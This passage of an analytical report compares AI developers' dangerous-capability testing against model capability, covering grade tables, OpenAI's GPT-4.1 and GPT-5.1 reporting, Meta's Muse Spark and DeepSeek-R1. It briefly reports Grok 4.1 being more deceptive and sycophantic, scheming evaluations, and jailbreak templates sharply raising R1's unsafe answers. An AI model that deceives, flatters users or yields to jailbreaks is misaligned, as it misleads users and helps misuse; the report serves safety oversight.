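An analyst could therefore reasonably record Z.ai as having tested in one area or in none. It is better to record separately whether a developer published a score on a relevant benchmark and whether it explained what the score meant for safety. Z.ai published a score for cyberattacks but did not explain what it meant for safety. That puts it closer to METR's standard for developers behind the frontier than one would expect from its F, though it would still need an explanation and a biology score to meet that standard.

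### Grades beside capability scores

The table lists Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of each graded model's ECI score beside its developer's risk-assessment grade. Four scores are missing, so the table uses those of related models instead.

| Developer | Graded model | ECI | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | C+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | C+ |
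| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | missing (Grok 4: 147.4; Grok 4.20: 154.3) | D- |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 146.6 | F |
| DeepSeek | V4 | missing (V3.2: 146.5) | F |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | missing (Qwen 3.5 Plus: 146.1) | F |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | missing (Mistral Medium 3: 135.4) | F |

The grades follow capability very closely. With either Grok model used in place of Grok 4.1, no company has a better grade than a company with a stronger model, though some grades are tied. The rank correlation between grades and capability is 0.94, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. For the Index's overall scores it is 0.87, partly because Anthropic comes first overall with only the third-highest ECI score.

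The substitute models affect the result somewhat. DeepSeek V3.2 is older and probably weaker than V4. If V4 scored about 150, level with GPT-5 as CAISI's tests suggest, it would rank above Grok 4 despite DeepSeek's worse grade, and the correlation would fall to 0.90. Mistral Medium 3 dates from May 2025, so its score probably makes Mistral look further behind than it was.

The correlation is also closer to one comparison between two groups than to nine separate pieces of evidence, because the companies fall into two clusters. The top four models are within about three points of each other, and their confidence intervals overlap so much that their order means little. Most of the others are at least eight points lower.

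The gap between the groups also depends on which models the reviewers graded. Before the institute stopped collecting evidence, Z.ai had released GLM-5.1 (ECI score 149.9) and Alibaba had released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max (150.2). Using these models would shrink Meta's ECI lead over the highest-scoring F-graded company from 8.5 points to about five.

Mistral's substitute score is about 11 points below those of the Chinese companies, yet all four got an F. Because F is the lowest grade, it would not show whether Mistral had a better excuse for not testing.

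### Why the Index can't separate capability from ties

If an analyst counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as strongly tied to the safety community and the other six companies as weakly tied, the first group averages 2.3 points on the Index's scale and the second 0.33, a gap of about two points. The scale gives 2.3 points for a C+, 1.3 for a D+, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F.

Meta is the only weakly tied company clearly in the top group. Its model scores about one ECI point below Anthropic's, well within the margin of error, but its grade is one point lower. Comparing only companies near the frontier therefore halves the gap in grades from two points to one. An analyst could infer that distance from the frontier explains about half of the difference in grades.

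That estimate isn't robust. If Grok 4.20 puts xAI in the top group too, the weakly tied companies there average 1.0 and the gap is 1.3 points, so distance seems to explain only about a third. If the reviewers had given Meta a C+ and xAI stayed out of the group, the gap would disappear and distance would seem to explain everything. Also, no strongly tied company is far behind the frontier, so the Index can't show whether ties lead a trailing developer to test.

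Meta's lower grade isn't clear evidence for ties either. In its summary, the institute cites the lack of manipulation tests as a weakness in Meta's work, but it found none from OpenAI either and gave OpenAI a C+. OpenAI does have other strengths, such as a wider range of tests and government testers in both Britain and the United States. Meta did better on timing, since outsiders finished testing its model before the company started using it widely internally, while at OpenAI they finished afterwards. Meta had also only recently caught up with the frontier, so its testing programme may have been less mature.

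Country and law also correlate with the grades. The top four companies are American (or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned), and all released their graded models after California's SB 53 took effect. xAI released Grok 4.1 about six weeks before the law took effect. The law's reporting duty can't be the main reason for Anthropic's or OpenAI's reports, since both companies published such reports before it existed, but it might partly explain Meta's.

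The Chinese companies had no similar duty. The institute found no binding national rules in China on assessing frontier risks, and suggested that companies there may make fewer voluntary pledges because they look to regulators for direction. Attributing the whole contrast between OpenAI and Z.ai to capability or ties would overlook this difference in legal duties.

### Grades that partly measure ties

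The risk-assessment grade also isn't independent of a developer's ties to the safety community. One of its indicators is whether outsiders test a model before release, and several of those outsiders belong to that community. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, worked with OpenAI and Meta. A company that hires such evaluators gets a better grade and, by the definition used here, has closer ties.

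Part of the correlation between ties and grades therefore arises because outside testing counts toward both. An analyst could avoid this by leaving outside testing out of the grade, or by judging ties only from founders, staff and funders. The institute has published enough evidence for the first option, but the analyst would have to regrade the companies because the reviewers' weights are unknown.

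The reviewers' own views may matter too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. These reviewers may give more credit for tests that the safety community invented than for other kinds of security work. This doesn't make the F grades wrong, since there was little evidence of relevant tests to grade. It matters more for the difference between a C+ and a D+, where the reviewers had to weigh long reports against each other.

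### Comparing models at the same level, eight months apart

Another way to take capability into account is to compare a trailing model with an older leading model at the same level. For example, GLM-5, from February 2026, has an ECI score of 146.6, and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has 146.7.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the older model, went through a much more demanding test than GLM-5. It was one of the chatbots in a randomised trial that Panoplia Laboratories ran, with funding and coordination from the Frontier Model Forum, to see whether chatbots helped novices do biological work in a real laboratory. The institute found no details of even a written biology test for GLM-5. Anthropic ran uplift trials in early 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored only 142.0.

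So others have thought such tests worthwhile for models no more capable than Z.ai's. If the level of capability fully explained the differences in testing, models with the same score would get similar testing.

However, in 2025 nobody had much experience with models at this level, so the leading developers had to find out what the models could do. By the time Z.ai released GLM-5, it could read those results and might have concluded that another trial would add little. A similar ECI score also doesn't guarantee similar abilities in biology. The comparison therefore counts against the claim that GLM-5 was too weak to be worth testing, but it doesn't address whether Z.ai could learn from earlier tests.

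### xAI near the frontier

xAI is the hardest case to explain by distance. When it released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the model was at the frontier by Epoch AI's measure. Its score of 147.4 was just above that of OpenAI's o3 (147.3) and well above that of Claude Opus 4 (143.4). Only o3-pro, at 148.1, was slightly ahead.

xAI released Grok 4 without a report on dangerous-capability tests. About six weeks later, in late August, it published a model card with some results. The company may have run the tests before the release and been slow to write them up. Either way, it couldn't say that its model was too far behind the frontier to need a report.

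xAI's November model card for Grok 4.1 shows why the reviewers were unimpressed. xAI found that the new model was more deceptive and more sycophantic than its predecessor. It deserves credit for publishing this, but it had no formal threshold for these traits, so the result had no stated consequence. xAI's reward programme for finding flaws also covers only ordinary security problems, not how its models behave.

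When the reviewers graded Grok 4.1, xAI had already released Grok 4.20, which scored within a point of Muse Spark. If xAI published no similar tests for Grok 4.20, the company's record near the frontier is worse than the D- suggests. If it did publish them, the reviewers based the grade on outdated evidence.

At first sight, xAI supports the view that ties matter, since it had a strong model and weak ties, and tested little. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. (Its founder, Elon Musk, personally supported SB 1047, an earlier Californian safety bill, but the reviewers saw little sign of that concern in the company's conduct.)

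But Meta also had a strong model and weak ties, and it published a long report with outside testers. The difference between xAI and Meta must come largely from something else, perhaps management, legal advice or the law itself. Since two companies with weak ties differ this much, it is hard to credit ties for the smaller differences between Meta and the leaders.

### Mistral and Amazon

Mistral has the strongest case for being too far behind the frontier to need extensive tests. Its lag reached almost 18 months in early 2026, according to the estimates given earlier. A few low scores on biology and cyber tests, with a short explanation, would have met METR's standard, but the institute found none.

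Mistral instead told Axios that the Index penalises open-source work, and that businesses using its open-weight models can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair criticism of some of the Index's other indicators, such as whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards, which is nearly impossible once anyone can download the model.

This argument is a poor answer to Mistral's F for risk assessment. A business can't choose sensible controls without knowing what the model can do, and a malicious user won't add any. Testing before release also matters more for open-weight models, because Mistral can't recall them once they are published. And the argument doesn't apply to the closed models Mistral sells, such as Mistral Medium 3.

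Mistral may also have little interest in these risks. The institute's reviewers found its leadership the most dismissive of frontier AI risk among the nine companies. That would fit an explanation based on ties or beliefs as well as one based on distance from the frontier, and Mistral's record alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

Amazon shows that a company outside the leading group can do more. In July 2025 it published a report on its tests of Nova Premier, then its most capable model, for risks involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It used automated benchmarks, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and uplift studies, and concluded that the model was safe to release.

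Amazon isn't in the Index, so it has no grade to compare with Mistral's. Its exact distance from the frontier is also uncertain, because Epoch AI lists its Nova Pro, Lite and Micro models without ECI scores. But if Amazon was well behind, as is commonly thought, adding it to the table would weaken the link between capability and testing. Choosing companies by leaderboard rank may therefore make the link look stronger than it is across the industry.

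Amazon, however, is an imperfect example of a developer that tests without ties to the safety community. It is a major investor in Anthropic, and it had promised to publish a framework under the Seoul commitments. These ties may have led it to test even though its own models were behind the frontier.

### A rating of written policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, another scorecard, published by the nonprofit SaferAI in December 2025, rated the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

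SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It applied the same criteria to every company, with no obvious allowance for developers with weaker models. A low score could therefore reflect either a careless policy or a short one that is reasonable for a company far from any threshold.

Some of the criteria are useful here because they have little to do with distance from the frontier. One is whether a company has an executive in charge of risk. A trailing developer can appoint one as easily as a leading developer can. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, while Cohere, Microsoft and G42 scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. The median was zero, and Cohere and G42 scored higher than most of the companies in the study.

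The study covers more trailing developers than the Index but leaves out those without a framework, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. It rates what companies promise, not the tests they run. The study and the Index both find that Anthropic has the strongest framework, but these findings aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute based the Index's evidence about frameworks on SaferAI's indicators and research, and left only the grading to its reviewers.

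## Comparing stronger and weaker models from the same developer

Hardly any company in the Index has a strong model and weak ties, or a weak model and strong ties, so comparing companies can't show whether model strength or ties explains differences in testing. Comparing models from a single company partly avoids this problem. When OpenAI releases a weaker model a few weeks after its best one, it has the same founders, much the same staff and the same home jurisdiction. If it tests the weaker model less, a difference in ties can't be the reason.

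In symbols, suppose the amount of testing a model gets is

T = a + bC,

where a stands for everything that is fixed about the developer, C is the model's capability and b is the effect of capability on testing. Subtracting one model from another makes a disappear, and the difference in testing is b times the difference in capability. The analyst doesn't have to measure ties or even define them. But the result applies only to that developer. One with strong ties might step up its testing faster as its models improve, which would give it a larger b than a developer with weak ties.

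### GPT-4.1, the model without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025 without a system card. According to *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*, OpenAI said the model didn't need one because it wasn't "frontier." A month later, when GPT-4.1 became available in ChatGPT, Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the decision on X. He argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and didn't surpass o3 in intelligence, so its safety considerations differed from those of a frontier model.

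CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that a spokesperson also pointed to two written policies. The first, the Preparedness Framework, prioritizes releases that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks aren't covered by an existing safeguards report. In the second, a 2023 statement, OpenAI said it would concentrate its safety testing on models more powerful overall than the industry frontier.

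The framework's condition depends on what the model can do, whereas the 2023 condition is a moving trigger, which can excuse a trailing developer indefinitely. GPT-4.1 probably didn't meet the framework's condition, since OpenAI judged even the much stronger o3, released two days later, to be below its High threshold in every category.

The table lists what OpenAI published about several of its models. The scores come from a later version of Epoch AI's index than the scorecard comparison used, so some differ by a few points.

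| Model | Release | ECI | What OpenAI published on catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | System card |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.5 | No system card |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 147.1 and 146.4 | Joint system card, with 16 pages on these risks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Full system card, with results from outside testers |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | Three sentences in an addendum |

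GPT-4.1 was clearly behind, scoring five points below OpenAI's own best model, o1 (142.7, December 2024), and seven below the frontier model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6, March 2025). OpenAI has fairly strong ties, yet it published much less about GPT-4.1. That supports the view that capability affects testing, or at least publication, independently of ties.

GPT-4.5 complicates this. OpenAI released it less than seven weeks before GPT-4.1, the two models had practically the same score, and o1 was already five points ahead of GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI (2025) gave GPT-4.5 a system card and reported extensive safety evaluations, which found no significant increase in risk over existing models. Capability therefore can't explain why OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-4.1.

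One possible reason is that GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model yet, so the company had less idea what to expect from it. Another is that OpenAI changed its policy. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment to test them. If OpenAI lowered its standard between February and April, part of the difference in how it treated the two models comes from that change rather than from the models themselves.

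Other critics objected that GPT-4.1 was new to most of its users, even if OpenAI had a stronger model. OpenAI promoted it as an improvement on GPT-4o, which many businesses used and scored about eight points lower. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, built a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. SplxAI found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Rewriting the instructions from scratch helped, but took four to five hours.

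That is a good argument for publishing ordinary safety results for every widely used model. It has little bearing on catastrophic risk, because a chatbot that strays from financial advice isn't necessarily better at helping to make a weapon.

### What OpenAI carried over from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes five in-house biology tests, including 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures that scientists had written from their own experience. SecureBio ran further biology tests. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used more than 100 hacking challenges and five simulated networks. The security firm Pattern Labs also set its own challenges, and the model solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but rated it High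 in that area as a precaution.

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covered the same framework in three sentences. OpenAI kept the High rating for biology and chemistry, along with the associated safeguards, and reported no new biology results. For cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, it said that tests on nearly finished versions showed no plausible chance of reaching High. It gave no scores and reported no outside testing of dangerous capabilities.

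OpenAI did publish new results on how the model behaves. It reran its tests of forbidden content, attempts to trick the model and harmful requests that include images, and it added tests on mental health and emotional dependence. Prioritising behaviour tests is sensible because a small update is unlikely to teach a model virology, but further training can easily change what it refuses to do. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content.

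Keeping a High rating without new tests is also cautious, since the safeguards stay in place regardless of what the tests would have found. Carrying over a rating below High is riskier, because an update could take the model past the threshold without anyone noticing. OpenAI ran new tests in the two areas where it relied on a lower rating.

OpenAI published only a short addendum for GPT-5.1 because the model closely resembled one the company had already tested. Distance from the frontier can't be the reason, since GPT-5.1 scored within half a point of GPT-5 and was less than a point behind the best public model on the day it came out. The addendum's length is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous OpenAI thought the model was.

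### Variants and smaller models

The GPT-5 card shows more directly how nearness to a threshold leads to testing. OpenAI offered a version called gpt-5-thinking-pro, which uses more computing power on each answer. For most safety tests, OpenAI treated the standard model's results as a good substitute and didn't repeat the tests on this version. It did test this version on biology, because the standard model was already near the High threshold and the extra computing power might improve performance.

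The same card shows why a weaker model can still need its own tests. GPT-5 mini scores 145.9 on the ECI, four points below GPT-5, but the mini reasoning model did better on the simulated networks. Without hints, it completed one of the five scenarios in two of 30 attempts, while the larger model completed none. With hints, it was the first OpenAI model to break into a simulated online retailer. OpenAI thought the difference probably came from how the two models build their solutions, since the larger one typically stopped sooner.

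The mini model was still not near the High threshold for cybersecurity, and two successes in 30 attempts is a small difference. But a developer would have been wrong to assume that the smaller model was weaker at everything.

Google DeepMind also plans its longer documents around families of models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an earlier comparison of seven companies, records that Google DeepMind announced it would publish a detailed technical report once per family. Individual models can still have their own documentation, as the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a separate 17-page card that included eight pages on catastrophic risks. But under this policy, readers may have to look up the family's report to learn how the company tested a particular model.

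Once a developer has built a test, running it again on a weaker model takes little extra work. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reuses a refusal test from the Grok 4 card, which measures whether the model will help with serious crimes, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Grok 4 Fast scored 144.6, about two points below Grok 4. A company with weak ties published at least some safety results for its weaker model, though a refusal test measures willingness to help and provides little evidence about ability.

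### The advantage of a tested sibling

OpenAI had good grounds to think GPT-4.1 wasn't dangerous, because it had tested stronger models of its own. A trailing company can't rely on such tests when judging its best model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 139.7, slightly higher than GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek had no stronger model to test. The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability results for R1.

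The formula above leaves this out. A better version is

T = a + bC − gS,

where S is 1 if the developer has already tested a similar or stronger model of its own and 0 if it hasn't, and g is how much less it tests as a result. The drop in testing from a flagship to a lesser sibling is then b times the capability gap, plus g. A trailing company at the same distance is entitled only to the first part.

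Suppose a developer's flagship scores 9 on some scale of testing, and its smaller model, eight ECI points behind, scores 2. If four of the seven points are lost because the developer tested the flagship, the other three are lost because the smaller model is less capable. A trailing company with the same attitude to safety, whose best model is also eight ECI points behind, has no stronger model to test, so it should score 6. An analyst who ignored the effect of the flagship's testing would expect only 2, and would excuse a company that had done very little.

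The numbers are invented, but the case of GPT-5.1 suggests that g is large. GPT-5.1 was practically as capable as GPT-5, but OpenAI's published account of catastrophic risks shrank from a long chapter for GPT-5 to three sentences for GPT-5.1. The comparison between o3 and GPT-4.1 therefore probably overstates the reduction in testing that lower capability alone justifies.

Here g mostly measures whether OpenAI published its results. OpenAI ran cyber tests on GPT-5.1 but did not publish the scores, and it may have done something similar for GPT-4.1.

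The evidence suggests that strong ties don't make a developer publish equally thorough tests for every model. If a full report were expected for each release, OpenAI would fall short as well as DeepSeek. But a trailing company can't cite GPT-4.1 as a precedent for testing nothing, because OpenAI had thoroughly tested more capable models.

### Meta before and after Muse Spark

Comparing one developer's best models over time avoids some of this difficulty, because at each date the developer has no stronger model on the market. The largest contrast is at Meta, which released Llama 4 as an open-weight model in April 2025 and Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026.

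For Llama 4, Meta published about one page on catastrophic risks. Microsoft's model catalogue entry, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, includes a copy of the model card, which describes "expert-designed" tests of whether the model could help someone plan or carry out an attack with chemical or biological weapons. It also mentions tests of automated cyberattacks. Meta gave no scores and didn't describe individual tests. The Future of Life Institute found nothing on automated AI research or scheming.

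Stanford CRFM's assessment, the *Meta Transparency Report*, quotes Meta's one-sentence conclusion that Llama 4 posed no risk of plausibly enabling a cyber catastrophe. The passage has no equivalent conclusion for chemical and biological weapons. Stanford CRFM gave Meta no credit for risk evaluation because Meta hadn't disclosed results. Meta may have tested Llama 4 seriously, but outsiders could not check.

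Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, describes tests of both the finished model and a "helpful-only" version without safety training, which better shows what the model could do if its refusals failed. The chemical and biological tests covered laboratory problems, designing DNA, getting orders past screening, and the practical steps that usually hold attackers back. On those practical steps, Muse Spark scored 67% for chemical threats and 50% for biological threats. The best scores among three unnamed open-weight models were 53% for chemical threats and 56% for biological threats.

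The chemical and biological results led to the "high risk" rating mentioned earlier. In cybersecurity, Meta found a wide margin. Muse Spark solved 65% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 43.5% on CyberGym, almost the same as GLM-5. Unlike Z.ai, Meta used its CyberGym score to assess cyber risk, which it judged to be moderate or lower.

Capability is an obvious explanation for the change, and Meta gives it too, citing the model's advanced reasoning. Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 and Muse Spark 152.6, a rise of almost 20 points. Meta's *rank* changed much less. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly seven months behind the frontier when it came out, counting from the first model to score at least as high. By the same rule, Muse Spark was nearly five months behind, although its score is uncertain enough that the lag could have been as short as one month. (The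 older version of the index put it at about two.)

If capability explains the longer report, the model's distance from a risk threshold probably mattered more than its distance from the capability frontier. The two are easy to confuse when comparing companies at a single date.

### Other explanations for Meta's change

Much else changed at Meta in that year. Muse Spark came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that Meta set up after releasing Llama 4. Its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk were the key decision-makers on whether the model had crossed a threshold. New leaders may have brought closer links to safety researchers, in which case Meta's ties weren't fixed either and the comparison no longer isolates capability. (OpenAI isn't constant over long periods either. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a 2026 reorganisation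 that merged its safety and research teams as Heidecke was leaving.)

New laws could explain why Meta published a report on Muse Spark at all. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for new models both took effect between the releases of Llama 4 and Muse Spark. The laws explain the report's length less well, because SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments. Meta's own rules don't explain much, because it already had a safety framework with risk thresholds when it released Llama 4. Its later framework did add loss of control over AI systems, which explains one part of the report.

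The change from open to closed release should have reduced the need for testing. Meta didn't examine what attackers could do by retraining Muse Spark, on the grounds that users have no access to its weights. It also put off a full assessment of whether the model could help skilled groups develop new kinds of biological weapon, because the model was available only in Meta's own products. Users could download and retrain Llama 4, so Meta had more reason to test it thoroughly, if it was capable enough to be worth testing.

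But closed release also makes it easier for a company to publish a finding of high risk. If a company finds that an open-weight model is high risk, it may have to cancel the release, because users can remove the safeguards. With Muse Spark, Meta could report a high risk, add refusals and monitoring, and still release the model. This could explain much of the difference in what Meta published about the two models, even if it tested both with equal care.

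The one-year comparison doesn't show how much each of these explanations contributes. Meta's later reports come closer to showing this, because less changed between them. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a variant of Muse Spark, for which Meta relied on safeguards it had already validated for the original, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1. In July 2026 Meta released a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.1, with an ECI score of 154.3. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that, without safeguards, high risk could no longer be ruled out in cybersecurity either.

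Meta had recently been far behind the frontier, but within three months, under much the same leadership and laws, it had a model that was worrying in a second area. It found this by repeating tests in an area where its previous model had seemed safely below the threshold. A much weaker model from the same division would show the effect of capability more clearly. If Meta devoted only a page to that model, as it did to Llama 4, new leadership and new laws would look less important.

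## When a trailing developer suddenly catches up: DeepSeek-R1 and later cases

Meta took a year to catch up, so its leadership and the law also had time to change. A developer that catches up within weeks makes a cleaner comparison, because its model moves much closer to the frontier while its founders, staff and funders stay almost the same. If distance from the frontier was its main reason for not testing, it should start testing soon afterwards.

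DeepSeek is the best-known example. By one estimate, its V3 model was almost ten months behind the frontier in December 2024. The next month it released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several well-known tests.

### What a catch-up should change

A developer that has never tested for dangerous capabilities could run a public question set such as LAB-Bench within weeks. An uplift trial takes longer, since the developer has to design the tasks, recruit participants and wait for them to finish.

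The capability excuse would be more credible if a developer tested little while it was behind, tested more within a few months of catching up, and focused on the dangers its new model had come closest to posing. Evidence that the developer caught up and still didn't test would count against the excuse, especially if other companies were testing models at the same level. The excuse would also look weak if testing rose only when a new law required it.

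R1 probably didn't need special safeguards, since even the stronger o3 was below OpenAI's High threshold in every category. But OpenAI knew this because it had tested o3, and it is reasonable to expect the same testing from DeepSeek.

### How R1 closed the gap

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its own reasoning model, says that several earlier attempts by other researchers had all failed to match the o1 models' general reasoning. R1 came out on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview and about a month after the version of o1 that DeepSeek used for comparison. DeepSeek's app soon topped Apple's download chart and NVIDIA's shares fell 17%, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

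DeepSeek started from the base version of V3 and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and simple rules checked whether each was correct and in the right format. The training then made answers more or less likely according to

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation),

where r is an answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. If four of 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, while the others earn nothing, each right answer gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary schools, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training.

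The resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then retrained the base model on about 800,000 examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The main training runs for R1-Zero and R1 together took less than 12 days on 512 chips. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of these steps at $294,000, not counting the base model.

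The table compares V3, R1 and o1 using DeepSeek's figures. The last column shows the share of the gap between V3 and o1 that DeepSeek closed with R1.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 | All |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 | 97% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 | All |
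| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 | 75% |
| Editing code (Aider Polyglot) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 | 24% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing the model from China, so the two companies may have tested under different conditions. Still, the pattern fits the training method. A computer can easily check a mathematical answer or run a program, so a model can practise these tasks on a large scale, but this practice doesn't teach it many new facts. On Epoch AI's broader index, R1 was still three points below o1.

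### R1 was much weaker at hacking

Independent tests make the catch-up look narrower. CAISI later ran R1 and its successors on the same benchmarks, including the cyber tests Cybench (hacking challenges) and CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws).

| Test (% solved) | R1 (January 2025) | R1-0528 (May 2025) | DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
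|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |

R1 solved only a sixth of the Cybench challenges. Its score on SWE-Bench Verified was about half as high in CAISI's tests as in DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek used a framework that led the model through a fixed procedure, while CAISI let it work as an agent that chose its own steps. CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', but the gap for R1 is unusually large. A model that struggles to work as an agent is less likely to be able to carry out a long cyberattack.

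The table doesn't include o1, so it can't show whether R1 had caught up with o1 in hacking. It does support a decent argument that R1 wasn't close to a cyber threshold in January 2025, and DeepSeek could have made that argument by publishing a low Cybench score.

The gap also soon reopened. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about five ECI points ahead of R1 by March, and o3 was seven points ahead by April. By the threshold method described earlier, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. Tunguz (2026), an investor, dates the widening later, using the Arena leaderboard, where open models stayed close for nearly a year after R1 and fell back in 2026. Users' votes there mostly reflect how much they like a model's answers in conversation, so a gap in long technical tasks could easily grow without showing in the rankings.

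Under a moving trigger, DeepSeek could therefore have claimed the excuse again by April. But R1 was getting better at hacking. The May update solved more than twice as many Cybench challenges as the January version, even though the leaders had pulled further ahead on general benchmarks.

### What DeepSeek published after catching up

The January paper has no section on safety tests. Its only other mentions of safety are brief, covering the final round of training for harmlessness and the finding that "safety RL" made R1 refuse some factual questions in Chinese. The refusals lowered R1's score on one benchmark to 63.7%. It could have exceeded 70% without them.

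Other developers were testing models of similar strength at about the same time. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4.5, which scored two ECI points below R1, and Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This comparison is stronger evidence than the one between GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because DeepSeek couldn't have relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's results, which didn't exist yet when it released R1.

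DeepSeek did publish a lot about safety later. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, and the expanded text of *DeepSeek-R1* has a long safety report. It includes:

- six public safety benchmarks, covering subjects such as self-harm, discrimination and crime
- 1,120 questions that DeepSeek's staff wrote in Chinese and translated into English
- 9,330 questions in 50 languages
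- 2,232 templates for "jailbreaks", instructions meant to trick a model into answering a harmful request.

These are serious tests, and some of the results are unflattering. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks to its own questions, R1's share of unsafe answers rose from 25.2% to 85.9%. With a filter outside the model, which looks for risky keywords and has V3 review the flagged conversations, the share was 4.3%.

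The tests in DeepSeek's safety report are general safety tests, which mostly measure whether a model gives harmful or biased answers, not how much it would help an attacker. A wrong answer to a question about making a weapon counts as unsafe even though it is useless. A model that refuses every such question may still have the knowledge to help, and its safety score doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the refusals. The report has no uplift trial, hacking challenge or test of automated AI research.

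The distinction matters especially for R1 because it is open-weight. DeepSeek says R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour, but this is true only with the filter. Without it, 28.9% of R1's answers in this category were unsafe, the highest share of any model in the comparison. People who download R1 don't get DeepSeek's filter, though the company advises them to build their own. NIST reported a similar weakness in the May update, R1-0528, which complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

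DeepSeek has also reportedly run tests that it didn't publish. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a *South China Morning Post* story, based on unnamed sources, that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, adds on its news page that the tests covered hacking and self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself. The reports don't give the results, the models tested or the dates, so the tests could have begun before R1 or well after it.

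The public record had hardly changed by 2026. DeepSeek released V4 in April. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June, found no dangerous-capability results or published safety framework. On public evidence, DeepSeek's catch-up in January 2025 led to more general safety reporting but no increase in dangerous-capability testing.

### Other explanations for DeepSeek's record

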